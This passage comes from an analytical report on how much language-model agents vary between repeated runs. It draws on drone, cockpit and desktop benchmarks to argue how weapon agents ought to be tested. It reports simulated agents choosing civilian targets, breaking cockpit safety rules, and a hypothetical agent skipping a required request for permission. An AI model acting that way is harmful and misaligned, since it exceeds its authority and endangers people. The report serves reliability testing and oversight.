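Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tried several ways of making agents more consistent. They used OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a desktop computer by clicking and typing, and ran each task three times in each setting. They compared the average success rate with pass^3, the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs. The two figures would be equal if every task had the same outcome each time, so the gap between them roughly measures how much outcomes vary.

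| Model | Change | Average success | Solved in all three runs | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Deterministic inference | 32.9% → 29.3% | 22.2% → 16.6% | 10.7 → 12.7 |
| OpenCUA | Deterministic inference | 22.6% → 25.9% | 12.5% → 18.0% | 10.1 → 7.9 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | Deterministic inference | 25.3% → 29.0% | 15.2% → 20.5% | 10.1 → 8.5 |
| GPT-5 | Clearer instructions | 57.6% → 68.1% | 45.4% → 57.6% | 12.2 → 10.5 |
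| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Clearer instructions | 70.2% → 73.1% | 61.2% → 67.3% | 9.0 → 5.8 |
| Kimi 2.5 | Clearer instructions | 50.8% → 55.5% | 35.7% → 38.2% | 15.1 → 17.3 |
| GPT-5 | Plan from earlier runs | 68.1% → 72.5% | 57.6% → 65.1% | 10.5 → 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plan from earlier runs | 73.1% → 73.0% | 67.3% → 66.2% | 5.8 → 6.8 |
| Kimi 2.5 | Plan from earlier runs | 55.5% → 56.3% | 38.2% → 42.4% | 17.3 → 13.9 |

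The deterministic setting combined a temperature of 0 with batch-invariant inference, so the same input should have produced the same output. It narrowed the gap for two models without closing it, and widened it for Qwen, which also became worse at the tasks. Since the token draw and the arithmetic no longer varied, the remaining differences probably came from the desktop, where a window may open a moment later in one run and produce a different screenshot. When the agent also received one fixed written plan for all its runs, the gap was 7.4 to 9.5 points, slightly smaller than with ordinary sampling.

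In a separate test, the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop that had no bearing on the task. The share of tasks that Claude solved in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5 had a smaller, statistically uncertain drop, and Kimi hardly changed.

Clearer instructions raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs for every model, but Kimi's average success rate rose even more, so the gap between the two widened. The researchers used the benchmark's scoring program to write these instructions, so they knew exactly what would count as success. A commander rarely knows that much about a mission in advance. The plans from earlier runs, which the researchers refined over two rounds, also depended on knowing which of those runs had succeeded. These plans helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude.

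The largest gains came from letting the agent retry up to five times after a simulated user explained what was wrong. This raised the share of tasks that Kimi solved in all three runs from 35.7% to 63.4%. Retries are much less practical for an aircraft with limited fuel.

### Two flights of the invented mission

The invented search mission shows what an early branch can cost. The made-up timings ignore turns.

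The search area is 10 kilometers wide from west to east, with the road along its southern edge. The woods, 4 kilometers wide and 4.5 kilometers deep, fill the northeastern corner. The launcher is under the trees, and a fuel truck is parked on the road. On both flights the aircraft enters at the southwestern corner with its full search fuel, enough for 60 minutes. It can search 0.75 square kilometers a minute.

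| Minute | Flight A, road first | Flight B, woods first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent orders the aircraft east along the road. | The agent orders the aircraft northeast to the woods. |
| 5 | The camera shows a truck. The agent has the aircraft circle it for 6 minutes, then rules it out as a launcher. | The aircraft reaches the edge of the woods and begins to search them. |
| 17 | The aircraft is searching the open ground in the south. | The camera shows the launcher, with 43 minutes of fuel left. |
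| 18 | The search continues. | The agent reports the position and requests permission for any further step. |
| 30 | The aircraft has searched 18 square kilometers. | The operator refuses and orders the aircraft home, with 30 minutes of fuel left. |
| 60 | The agent reports one fuel truck, no launcher and 40.5 square kilometers searched. The aircraft flies home. | The aircraft has already left. |

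Both flights follow the orders. Flight A uses all its search fuel, finds a truck and makes no request. Flight B uses half its fuel, finds the launcher and makes one request, which a person has to answer. These differences follow from a single choice in the first round, where the agent had good reasons for either option.

The two flights could still end similarly. Suppose that in flight A the agent sends the aircraft north to the woods as soon as it reaches the end of the road. The aircraft would arrive shortly before minute 16 and, if the search there again took 12 minutes, would find the launcher just before minute 28, with about 32 minutes of fuel left instead of 43. A tester who recorded only whether the agent found the launcher would record the same result for both flights. But the launcher is mobile, and if its crew drove it away at minute 25, the aircraft in flight A would reach the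 clearing too late to find it.

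## Measured differences between runs of drone and cockpit agents

The agents in these measurements edited code, looked up facts or operated office software. Several research groups have also had language models control simulated drones, or the switches in a simulated cockpit, and repeated the same missions. None of these aircraft carried a weapon, but their tasks resemble the invented search mission much more than repairing Django does.

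### Five easy missions, five times each

*Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents 120 simulated missions for a single drone. "Zero-shot" means that the models had no special training for flying drones. The simulator combines Unreal Engine 5, a video-game engine, with the flight-physics software Cosys-AirSim. Each mission order is one sentence, such as an instruction to read a car's license plate or follow the main road. At each step, the model receives the current camera image, up to two earlier images and a list of its past actions. It replies with one movement, such as 20 meters forward, and may add a report or declare the mission finished. It has 20 steps, or 50 for a patrol.

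The researchers ran 22 models through 30 of the missions, three times each, mostly at a temperature of 0.7. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 34.8% of its flights. People who flew the same missions with a keyboard succeeded on 84.4%.

The researchers had one model, Gemini 3 Flash, fly the five easiest missions five times with different seeds to see how much the results vary. Its success rate averaged 54.2%, with a standard deviation of 17.9 percentage points between repetitions. Its collision rate, the share of steps on which the drone hit something, was 0.0% in every repetition.

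A spread of 17.9 points looks enormous beside the KTH coding study, where the best and worst of ten scores were at most 6 points apart. But the KTH scores were averages over 500 tasks. Here each score covers five flights, so a single flight changes it by 20 points. If every flight had an independent 54.2% chance of success, the standard deviation of a five-flight score would be

√(0.542 × 0.458 / 5) = 0.223, or 22.3 points

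The measured spread is a little smaller, as it should be if some of the missions were easier than others. So the 17.9 points are roughly what chance would produce with so few flights. They do show that outcomes changed between repetitions, because the spread would have been zero if each mission had always ended the same way. (Twenty-five flights can't average exactly 54.2%, since each counts for 4 points. Thirteen successes in 24 would fit, so one flight is probably missing from the figures.)

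The steady collision rate is more interesting for a weapons tester. If an agent's success varies but its safety does not, the tester might be able to vouch for its safety and leave the success rate to the commander's judgment. But the collision rate may have stayed at zero because the five missions contained little to hit. On the 30-mission set, which includes a forest and a city, the same model collided on 4.9% of its steps. A program that picked its moves at random collided on only 0.1% of steps there, but it hardly got any closer to its targets, so a low collision rate can also result from a drone not approaching anything.

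Twenty-five flights are also too few to rule out occasional collisions. If one flight in twenty involved a collision, a series of 25 would still have no collisions 28% of the time.

The small number of flights also weakens a result about temperature. On the five easy missions, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 40.0% of flights at a temperature of 0, 57.1% at 0.7 and 46.7% at 1. Navaratnarajah and colleagues suggest that some randomness helps the agent recover from early mistakes. That may be true, but with three flights per mission, these percentages correspond to about 6, 8 and 7 successes, so the best and worst settings differ by about two successes.

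The spreads for the 30-mission set are harder to use. For the model Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, the researchers report an average success rate of 2.2% and a standard deviation of zero over three runs. That would mean every run scored 2.2%, which is impossible because one success in 30 missions is 3.3%. Either the researchers calculated these spreads in some other way, or the table contains an error.

Navaratnarajah and colleagues warn that their simulator leaves out sensor noise, moving obstacles and adversaries. Simulated flights also continue after a collision, which would often end a real flight. Unlike in the invented mission, the target or a clue to it is already partly visible in the first image, so the model seldom has to make a choice like the one between the road and the woods. Runs of a real search could well vary more than these simulated ones.

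### Emergencies in a simulated cockpit

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models as copilots on two light aircraft, the Cessna 172S and the Piper PA-44. The captain flies the aircraft, while the model reads the instruments and works the switches during an emergency such as an engine failure or an electrical fire. The researchers wrote 73 tasks from the manufacturers' handbooks but did not give the models the emergency procedures, so each model had to recall them from its training.

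A run succeeds only if every required control and system ends up in the right state and the model breaks no safety rule on the way. Correcting a mistake afterwards doesn't cancel it. Twelve models attempted each task three times at a temperature of 0.2, which made 2,628 runs.

The simulated cockpit is deterministic, so when two runs of a task end differently, the difference must come from the model or the servers it runs on. Of the 876 model-task pairs, each run three times, 268 (30.6%) included both a success and a failure. The share of pairs where the result can vary is probably higher, since three runs are too few to reveal many of them. A model that completes a task nine times in ten will succeed in all three runs 73% of the time.

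Two of the models had almost the same success rate but differed in nearly everything else. The counts below follow from the published rates.

| | Qwen3.7-Max | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, out of 219 | 129 | 130 | 159 |
| Tasks completed in all three runs, out of 73 | 37 | 31 | 39 |
| Runs with a safety violation, out of 219 | 21 | 1 | 6 |
| Failed items that failed again in another run of the task | 88.3% | 56.4% | 64.7% |

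Qwen succeeded in all three runs of 37 tasks, which account for 111 of its 129 successes. The other 18 came from tasks with mixed results, so it had at most 18 such tasks. Gemini succeeded in all three runs of 31 tasks, which account for 93 successes, and its other 37 came from mixed tasks. A mixed task can contain at most two successes, so Gemini had at least 19 of them. Gemini's results were therefore less repeatable than Qwen's, although it succeeded in one more run overall.

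Qwen also repeated its failures more often. When it missed a goal or broke a rule, it nearly always did the same in at least one of the other two runs. This helps testers, because a repeated failure is easy to find and may be possible to fix. A tester who ran each task only once would have missed some of Gemini's failures.

But a tester who preferred Qwen for its repeatability would be choosing the model that broke a safety rule in 21 runs instead of 1. Like its older relative on the five easy drone missions, Gemini varied in success but hardly at all in safety. The evidence is better here because it comes from 219 runs, and the tasks gave other models plenty of opportunity to break the rules. Across all twelve models, 296 runs contained a violation.

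Many failures came from skipping a required step that the model had carried out in another run of the same task. Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol had done 88.0% of its skipped steps in another run, and the other models between 44.4% and 89.2%. This suggests that more knowledge of the handbook wouldn't prevent all of these failures. It doesn't prove that the models had mastered the procedure, because the comparison between runs ignored the order of the steps and whether the other run succeeded.

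In one run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to an electrical fire in the Cessna by switching off everything except the standby battery, which it reasoned should stay in its normal position. The simulated fire therefore kept burning. The model checked the warning light several times and found it still on, but dismissed it because the light might stay lit until a reset. It then opened the cabin vents and turned the power back on, both of which the handbook forbids until the fire is out. The model completed 4 of its 30 electrical-fire runs correctly.

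These results cover two types of light aircraft in a cockpit made of switches and readings. Yuan and colleagues state that the results do not replace tests under real operating conditions. A real copilot would have the checklist at hand, which might prevent many of the omissions.

### One model in charge of ten drones

In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) had a single model direct ten simulated drones through ArduPilot, an open-source flight-control program. They tested six models on four missions and ran each combination ten times. They report that every run of a combination started from identical conditions and that all the variation came from the model.

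In the formation mission, the drones had to form a star, land and switch off their motors without colliding. The researchers gave each drone a distant place in the star so that the flight paths would cross. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 6 of 10 runs and had three collisions, while GLM 4.7 succeeded in 5 and had two. There were too few runs to establish which model is better, but each both succeeded and failed from the same start.

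Sometimes the runs differed mainly in how they ended. In a mission to photograph a rectangular area, Grok 4.1 Fast covered the area in all ten runs, but in three it did not finish with every drone landed and switched off. Its success rate is 100% for coverage alone, but 70% if the drones must also be landed and switched off. The control software had a built-in reminder for an agent that tried to finish while drones were still in the air.

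One of the missions can't be used to measure divergence because the agent did not receive the same information in each run. The drones had to collect humidity and temperature readings, and the agent then decided whether to water a field. The researchers generated the readings so that watering was the right decision in about half the runs. A different decision in another run might therefore have been correct.

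Iannoli and colleagues also explain that, because identical inputs can produce different swarm behavior, researchers have turned to success rates over repeated experiments and measures of whether a swarm converges. This is sensible, but it discards most of the detail of each run. The researchers do report the average and spread of flight time and battery use, but only for fully successful runs. If a tester treated the invented mission this way and counted finding the launcher as success, the fuel statistics would exclude flight A, which used up all its search fuel and is the flight a commander would most want to know about.

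### A reliability score that counts something else

Some published scores for drone agents look much more reassuring. Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah (2026), in *α³-Bench*, tested 17 models on missions in the form of a dialogue between a drone and its operator, with a simulated mobile network that sometimes degrades. One of their measures is called reliability:

reliability = n / (n + n_fail)

Here n is the number of valid mission dialogues and n_fail is the number of failed ones. A dialogue fails if the model can't produce it in the required format within three attempts. The instructions become stricter after each failed attempt. A reliability of 1.00 therefore means that the model produced every dialogue in the required format within three attempts.

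The final score is the average score multiplied by reliability and two related factors, none of which can exceed 1. ChatGPT-4o scored 0.976 both before and after the multiplication, so its reliability must have been 1.00. GPT-5.2-Chat had a higher average, 0.986, but its final score was only 0.514. It did well on the missions when its output was valid, but penalties for failed or repeated attempts reduced its score by almost half.

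Another measure, "tool consistency", is the share of tool calls that have a matching result within the same dialogue. All 16 models in the main results table score 1.000 on it. Neither measure compares one run with another, so an agent that searched the north of the invented area on one flight and the south on the next could score 1.00 on both measures. Ferrag and colleagues also set the temperature to 0 and fixed the seeds, which makes their results easier to reproduce but hides some of the variation an operator might encounter.

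### Agents that choose targets

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, comes closer to military use, but it covers models that help a headquarters plan rather than models that fly a weapon. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises, set in three regions, in which language models acted as agents and selected targets over several turns. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, none specially adapted for military work.

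All three models chose civilian targets. Llama 3.1 ordered an average of 3.47 strikes on them per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 ordered 0.90. The models' choices became more harmful as a crisis went on. The average value for simulated civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

These averages compare models and stages of a crisis, but they don't show how much two runs of the same crisis with the same model would differ. An average of 0.90 could mean one civilian strike in each of nine simulations out of ten, or nine strikes in a single simulation and none in the other nine. A tester who ran one simulation would have a 90% chance of seeing a strike in the first case, but only a 10% chance in the second.

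Scout AI's demonstration involved an armed drone, but an outsider can't use one film or Drinkall's averages to calculate how often an armed agent would act differently across runs that start from the same conditions.

The civilian studies can fill part of this gap. They show that a language-model agent controlling an aircraft or its systems can complete a task in one run and fail it in another from the same starting point, as it can with software. A weapon that uses similar models in the same kind of loop should be expected to vary too, unless its developer can show otherwise.

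The civilian percentages are a poor guide to how much a weapon's behavior would vary between runs. A weapons developer might reduce the variation by training the model for its job, giving it written procedures and restricting its choices. Real sensors, a broken radio link and an enemy who hides or moves could increase it. These studies don't show which effect would be larger.

The drone and cockpit tests also didn't include an order to wait for permission before using force, so they don't measure how often an agent would ignore one. The closest equivalent is the handbook's rule against opening the vents before the fire is out. It forbids an action until a condition is met, just as the order in the invented mission forbids any step beyond reporting until the operator agrees. A weapons tester could use Yuan and colleagues' method of checking the complete record of every run for a forbidden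 step, but would have to measure the rate of violations on the weapon itself.

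## Repeatability and predictability

A system can be repeatable without being predictable, or predictable without being repeatable. Measuring a violation rate on the weapon itself takes many runs. A developer might propose running each scenario only once if the software always does the same thing from the same starting conditions, but this treats the two properties as one.

### A die and a doubling rule

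A system is repeatable if the same inputs produce the same behavior each time. It is predictable if a tester or operator can say in advance what it will do, or within what limits. In *Autonomy artificial intelligence and robotics*, the International Committee of the Red Cross calls predictability and reliability essential to complying with the law of armed conflict. A weapon can be predictable and reliable without being exactly repeatable.

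Throws of a fair die are not repeatable, because nobody can throw the same number at will, but the results are predictable over many throws. In 600 throws, a six will come up about 100 times, and the count will be between 82 and 118 about 95% of the time.

A process can be repeatable but unpredictable. One example is a rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops any whole-number part, and repeats. Starting from 0.3, the rule always gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. Starting from 0.300001, it gives almost the same numbers at first, but the difference doubles at every step. After 19 steps, the first sequence is at 0.4 and the second is at about 0.92. Someone who knows the starting number to only six decimal places can't say anything about where the sequence will be after 20 steps.

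Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence. A chaotic system has this property and is also deterministic and nonlinear, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast a small difference d grows. After n steps the difference is about d × e^(λn), so it grows if λ is positive. For the doubling rule, λ is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69.

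*Causal Determinism*, an entry in the same work, concludes that for humans and other finite agents, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all." That goes a little too far for a tester of a deterministic system, who can sometimes enter exactly the same input twice and predict the second result from the first. How much this helps in predicting a weapon's behavior in use depends on how often the weapon receives an input that someone has already tested.

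### The argument for deterministic inference

Determinism has a good name in aviation. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, note that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires deterministic execution of flight-critical software. For a language-model agent, the argument would go like this:

1. Once engineers have fixed the configuration and the random draws, the model's output is a function of its input.
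2. The inputs from the tests recur in the field, exactly or nearly.
3. Therefore the behavior that the testers approved recurs in the field.

Engineers can largely make the first premise true with batch-invariant routines or their faster successors. Hydari and Iqbal write it as Y = D(P(· | S), R), where P gives the model's token probabilities in state S, R is the state of the pseudo-random generator, and D is the procedure that picks tokens. The formula does not specify which states S the agent will encounter.

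Edward Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, argues that determinism is a property of models of a system, not of the physical system, and depends on how one defines inputs and behavior. The invented agent can be deterministic if the input is the text and images its model receives, but not if the input is the commander's order, because the wind and clouds also affect what the aircraft does.

### Inputs that almost recur

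The second premise, taken exactly, is false for almost any agent with live sensors. Suppose the invented agent receives only its position to the nearest 10 meters, its heading to the nearest degree and its fuel to the nearest tenth of a minute. The search area contains 900,000 positions, which, with 360 headings and 600 fuel readings, makes about 194 billion combinations. The aircraft could reach only some of them, but a million tests would still cover very few of those. Camera images would add far more combinations, and if the model's input includes the history of the flight, an early difference remains in the input for the rest of the mission.

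An engineer could make inputs recur by giving the agent less information. If the software reduced every situation to one of ten summaries, such as "truck in sight, fuel above half", testers could try all ten. The engineer would also have to remove the history from the input, since six rounds of ten possible summaries make a million histories. Two almost equal fuel readings could still produce different summaries if they fell on opposite sides of the halfway mark. Such an agent would be easy to test, but it would differ little from older mission plans with if-then branches.

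With richer inputs, the argument has to rely on near matches, so it must also assume that similar inputs produce similar outputs. This is true of a simple autopilot that turns the rudder in proportion to the heading error, since an error of 2.1 degrees moves the rudder slightly more than an error of 2.0. But an agent that chooses between the road and the woods has no halfway option, so at some point a small change in the input must switch its choice.

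Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) tested two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*. They made tiny changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the input text inside a model. Most of the tiniest changes disappeared in rounding and left the model's internal result identical to the last bit. Occasionally one grew from layer to layer, and rounding errors then dominated the result. Only much larger changes had effects that reflected the change itself rather than rounding errors.

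They then constructed an input for which the two leading tokens had almost equal scores, and tested grids of about 200 by 200 points around it, spaced 10⁻¹⁰ apart. Between 15% and 16% of neighboring points differed in which token scored highest. Each grid contained about 800 separate patches, rather than two regions divided by a single border.

This was an artificial near-tie. On ordinary prompts, the leading token was ahead by 0.54 to 0.98 on average, and the tiny changes hardly reduced that lead. Similar inputs usually give the same token, and the risk of a different one is concentrated in near-ties. A tester can't easily list these in advance, and a single one can send the aircraft to the other end of the search area.

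Whether a system is repeatable can also depend on how close it is to chaos. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, fed models the weighted average of all their candidate tokens instead of one chosen token. This loop either repeated itself or became chaotic, with positive Lyapunov exponents, depending on the temperature and other settings. In the smallest model, changing only the batch layout altered the text of 173 of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 of 192 repeating ones. Ordinary agents should be less sensitive, because choosing a single token discards small differences unless they change which token is chosen.

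### The same order in other words

Two commanders would rarely give the same order in the same words, so rewording is a more realistic test of nearly identical inputs than changing a number in its tenth decimal place. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested how rewording affects the military advice that models give. Five models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) each received a description of a fictional crisis between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait and wrote a free-form recommendation to the American president.

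The researchers first ran 20 simulations per model at a temperature of 1. In each simulation, they collected 20 answers to the same prompt and compared all 190 pairs. They measured inconsistency by subtracting each pair's BERTScore from 1, so identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. BERTScore uses a separate language model to match each token in one text to the most similar token in the other. In a trial on other texts, replacing words with synonyms produced an average inconsistency of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37. The researchers treated 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference in meaning.

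All five models gave answers that differed by more than a change of wording would explain. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, the first advised withdrawing a damaged destroyer and sending no more personnel for now. The second recommended spending $200 million on faster delivery of automated defense systems and permitting the use of flares and sound cannons. Answers varied less when the models had to respond to a specific incident, perhaps because the incident left fewer reasonable options.

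For the rewording test, the researchers wrote two alternatives to each bullet point of the prompt and combined them at random into 20 versions with the same meaning. They set the temperature to 0 and collected one answer to each version. They left out Claude because its provider did not promise deterministic output at temperature 0.

The detailed results of Shrivastava and colleagues support a weaker claim than their abstract, which says that rewording a prompt can cause more inconsistency than sampling. Rewording at temperature 0 produced about as much inconsistency as sampling at a temperature of 0.2 in three models, and less than that in GPT-4. At a temperature of 1, sampling clearly had the larger effect. To match sampling at 0.6 or more, the researchers had to change the substance of the prompt, such as which crisis it described or what role the model had.

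Setting the temperature to 0 therefore removed much of the variation in the advice, but the answers to reworded prompts still differed more than texts with the same meaning should. The rewording may not explain all of the remaining variation, because a rented model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0.

These models are now outdated, as are some of the largest figures on the effects of rewording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a review, cites earlier work that found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Newer models seem less sensitive to rewording, though not uniformly. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on research questions and airline customer service. They divided the success rate on five rewordings of each task by the success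 rate on the original, and capped the result at 1. The scores varied widely between models, and the latest models generally showed "modest improvements".

They also changed the form of the agents' observations, for example by reordering data fields or switching date formats, and most models scored close to the maximum. This result is encouraging for an aircraft whose sensor messages may change format. But the score compares average success rates, which can stay the same even if the outcomes of many individual tasks change. On the desktop tasks described earlier, purely cosmetic changes reduced the share that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved on all three attempts. Rabanser and colleagues also have a score called "predictability", but it measures whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success.

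Results from tests outside agent work are just as mixed. *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models usually cope better with rewording, although gaps remain. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 dilemmas with reworded versions and found no statistically reliable shift in the priorities of four models. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), by contrast, models that graded other models' work often disagreed when the researchers rephrased the instructions. Human annotators rated the equivalence of those versions at only 76 out of 100, so some of the rewording may have changed the task.

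None of these studies tested an armed agent or a search from the air. They do suggest that rewording has become a smaller problem. A developer could reduce it further by giving commanders a fixed form for their orders, but the camera images would still change.

### One seed is one draw

A developer could still test the agent with one seed and then install the same seed on every aircraft. Hydari and Iqbal compare a seeded run to a Monte Carlo simulation, a program that estimates odds by working through many random cases. An analyst can repeat any single run of such a program exactly, but wouldn't use one run to estimate the odds.

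Suppose the invented agent skips the request for permission on 2% of flights, averaged over all seeds. In one test scenario, a randomly chosen seed has a 98% chance of passing. If it passes once, it will pass every time that scenario is rerun with the same seed, so a thousand runs give no more information about the other seeds than one run does.

In the field, the agent receives slightly different text than in testing, so the same random draws can select different tokens. If changing the input has the same effect as making new random draws, the aircraft will still skip the request on about 2% of flights, or 10 in 500, even though every flight uses the approved seed.

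Choosing the seed that performs best makes the problem worse. If an agent succeeds on 90% of flights, any given seed has a 35% chance of passing all ten scenarios in a test (0.9¹⁰). A developer who tries 20 seeds is almost certain to find at least one that passes, and may sincerely believe the seed is good. In new situations, the agent would still fail on about one flight in ten.

At a temperature of 0 there is no random seed to choose, but a test still follows only one path from each input. In the KTH coding study, setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread of scores for any combination of model and scaffold.

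### What exact replay is good for

Repeatable software is still useful to testers, especially after an accident. Suppose the invented agent skips the request for permission in minute 31. If the aircraft saved the model's complete input and the state of the random-number generator, investigators can restore the configuration and reproduce the decision. They can then delete a low-fuel warning from the input and run the same round with the same random draws. If the agent now asks for permission, the warning made the difference in this case, and the investigators can repeat the comparison with other seeds to see how often it does. Without repeatability, they couldn't tell whether the deletion or a new draw had changed the result.

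For the rest of the loop, investigators can replay recorded tool results until the agent issues a different command. If the aircraft originally flew south but turns north in the simulation, the recorded images no longer match its path, and investigators need a simulator to generate new ones.

Exact replay also makes regression tests more precise. These tests check whether a software change has broken something that used to work. If engineers change only the parser, which extracts commands from the model's text, the model should produce the same text for every saved input. Any difference in the commands must then come from the change to the parser. If they retrain the model, its wording will change almost everywhere, so they have to compare actions rather than text.

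An inspector could use replay to check that an aircraft ran the approved model. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) proposes that developers commit to a level of reproducibility for their agents. At the strictest level, a replay must match the original output for every context and seed. For agents that write prose, the paper accepts a similarity score of 0.10, where 1 is identical. But outputs from different providers' models had an average similarity of 0.114, so a substituted model might pass the looser standard.

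Repeatable draws can also reduce the number of runs needed to compare two versions of an agent. Let X be the old version's result on a flight and Y the new version's, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The variance of the difference is

Var(Y − X) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

If both versions face the same random draws, they tend to succeed and fail on the same flights. This positive covariance reduces the noise in the measured difference between them.

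In a made-up example, the old and new versions fly 400 simulated flights each, and the old one finds the launcher on 60% of them and the new one on 65%. If the random draws are independent, the standard error of the 5-point difference is 3.4 points, so the improvement could easily be luck. If both versions use the same random draws, and only the new one succeeds on 7% of flights and only the old one on 2%, the standard error falls to 1.5 points. The engineers would need about 2,100 flights per version to reach that precision with independent draws.

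The gain depends on both versions using the same random draws at the same points, and a single extra token in one version is enough to misalign them. Engineers can still give both versions the same launcher position, wind and clouds by generating each condition from its own random sequence, and most of the benefit would probably come from sharing these conditions.

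## The distribution of trajectories as the thing to be tested

Engineers comparing two versions of an agent want to know how often each one finds the launcher, which they can't learn from a single flight. Anyone judging whether an agent is fit for use has the same problem. Tests therefore need to cover the whole range of trajectories that the agent can produce from a given start, and how likely each one is.

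### What the distribution is

In the notation of the agent loop, where Y is an output, A an action and O an observation, a trajectory of K rounds is

τ = (Y₁, A₁, O₁, …, Y_K, A_K, O_K)

Let x be the scenario and c the configuration. The distribution gives every possible trajectory a probability, P(τ | x, c), which is a product over the rounds:

P(τ | x, c) = Π_k P(Y_k | H_k, c) × P(O_k | H_k, A_k, x)

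H_k is the starting text plus everything that has happened before round k. The model determines the first factor, and the environment determines the second. The action has no separate factor because the parser reads it directly from the output. If the invented aircraft's agent chooses the woods with probability 0.38, and the camera then shows the launcher with probability 0.5, this opening has probability 0.38 × 0.5 = 0.19. On a real aircraft, the configuration affects the second factor too, because a slower computer receives a later image.

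Nobody can calculate this product for a real mission, because nobody has a formula for what the camera will see. But each run is a random draw from the distribution, so a tester can learn about the distribution by running the agent repeatedly.

However, the tester can't list the whole distribution. The invented agent has five commands, so a run of 50 decisions can follow any of 5⁵⁰ sequences, or about 9 × 10³⁴, without counting differences in coordinates or wording. Two hundred flights would probably produce 200 different trajectories, and a list of them would give the tester almost no help in predicting the next flight.

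### Features that a tester can count

Testers can get around this by measuring features. A feature is anything a tester can work out from the record of a run, such as whether the agent reported the right position. Its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the trajectories that have it. Millions of different flights can end in a correct report, but the tester only has to count how many of the 200 did.

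For the invented mission, a tester might choose these:

| Feature | What the tester notes for each run | What the tester reports |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Correct report, wrong report or nothing found | The share of runs with each ending |
| Forbidden events | Whether the aircraft left the search area or went beyond reporting without permission | The number of runs with each event |
| Time and fuel | The minute of the report and the fuel left | The median and spread, with failed runs included |
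| Plan | Which part of the area the aircraft searched first | The share of runs with each plan, and how they ended |
| Worst cases | The most serious error in the run | A description of each of the worst runs |

Rabanser and colleagues give formulas for several of these. They compare runs by how often each type of action occurs and, separately, by the order of the actions. The order score uses the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other. They divide it by the length of the longer sequence and subtract the result from 1.

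Suppose one run of the invented mission ends with "report, request permission, fly closer" and another with "report, fly closer, request permission". Both runs contain the same actions equally often, so they match perfectly on frequency. Their edit distance is 2 out of 3, which gives an order score of only 0.33. Rabanser and colleagues found that the agents they tested were much more consistent in which types of action they took than in the order they took them, and for a weapon, whether a run is acceptable can depend on that order.

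But the order score would fall just as far if the agent swapped two harmless steps. Because the score doesn't distinguish dangerous differences between runs from harmless ones, a tester also needs a check for each forbidden event.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat it as a separate, hard constraint, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still have a good average. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for a run that reaches the correct end state but breaks a mandatory rule, and argues that good marks elsewhere should not make up for the violation.

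### A new configuration has a new distribution

The c in the formula matters as much as the x. If an engineer rewrites the prompt, stores the weights at lower precision or installs a newer model, the token probabilities change, and so does the distribution of trajectories. The old runs are still evidence about the old configuration, but the engineer needs new runs or a good argument to establish whether they also apply to the new one.

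*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) compared 126 combinations of a model and the program that runs its loop. With one of these programs, weak models stopped after a few steps, while strong models explored for more than 40 turns. A better model may therefore behave quite differently from the one it replaces.

Even the load on the server can change how many tasks an agent solves. *ReFold* (Su, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to shorten a coding agent's history. In the comparison runs without shortening, the agent solved 38 of 50 tasks when the server handled 8 sessions at once, 31 with 16, 20 with 32 and 7 with 48. The model, the tasks and the temperature of 0 stayed the same. A task ended if the agent waited ten minutes without receiving a token, which probably explains much of the drop. If several aircraft shared one model, the description of the configuration should therefore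 include the number in the air.

### Two systems that both succeed 70% of the time

Testers most often report a success rate, which can hide a large difference between systems. For example, hypothetical system A has a 70% chance of success in every scenario, independently on each run, while hypothetical system B always succeeds in 70% of the scenarios and always fails in the rest.

If a tester runs each of 100 scenarios once, A will succeed in about 70, usually between 61 and 79, and B in exactly 70 if its scenarios split in that proportion. The tester can't tell the systems apart from these totals. More runs of the same scenarios separate them at once:

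| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Scenarios with a different result on a second run | 42% | 0% |
| Scenarios with five successes in five runs (pass^5) | 17% | 70% |
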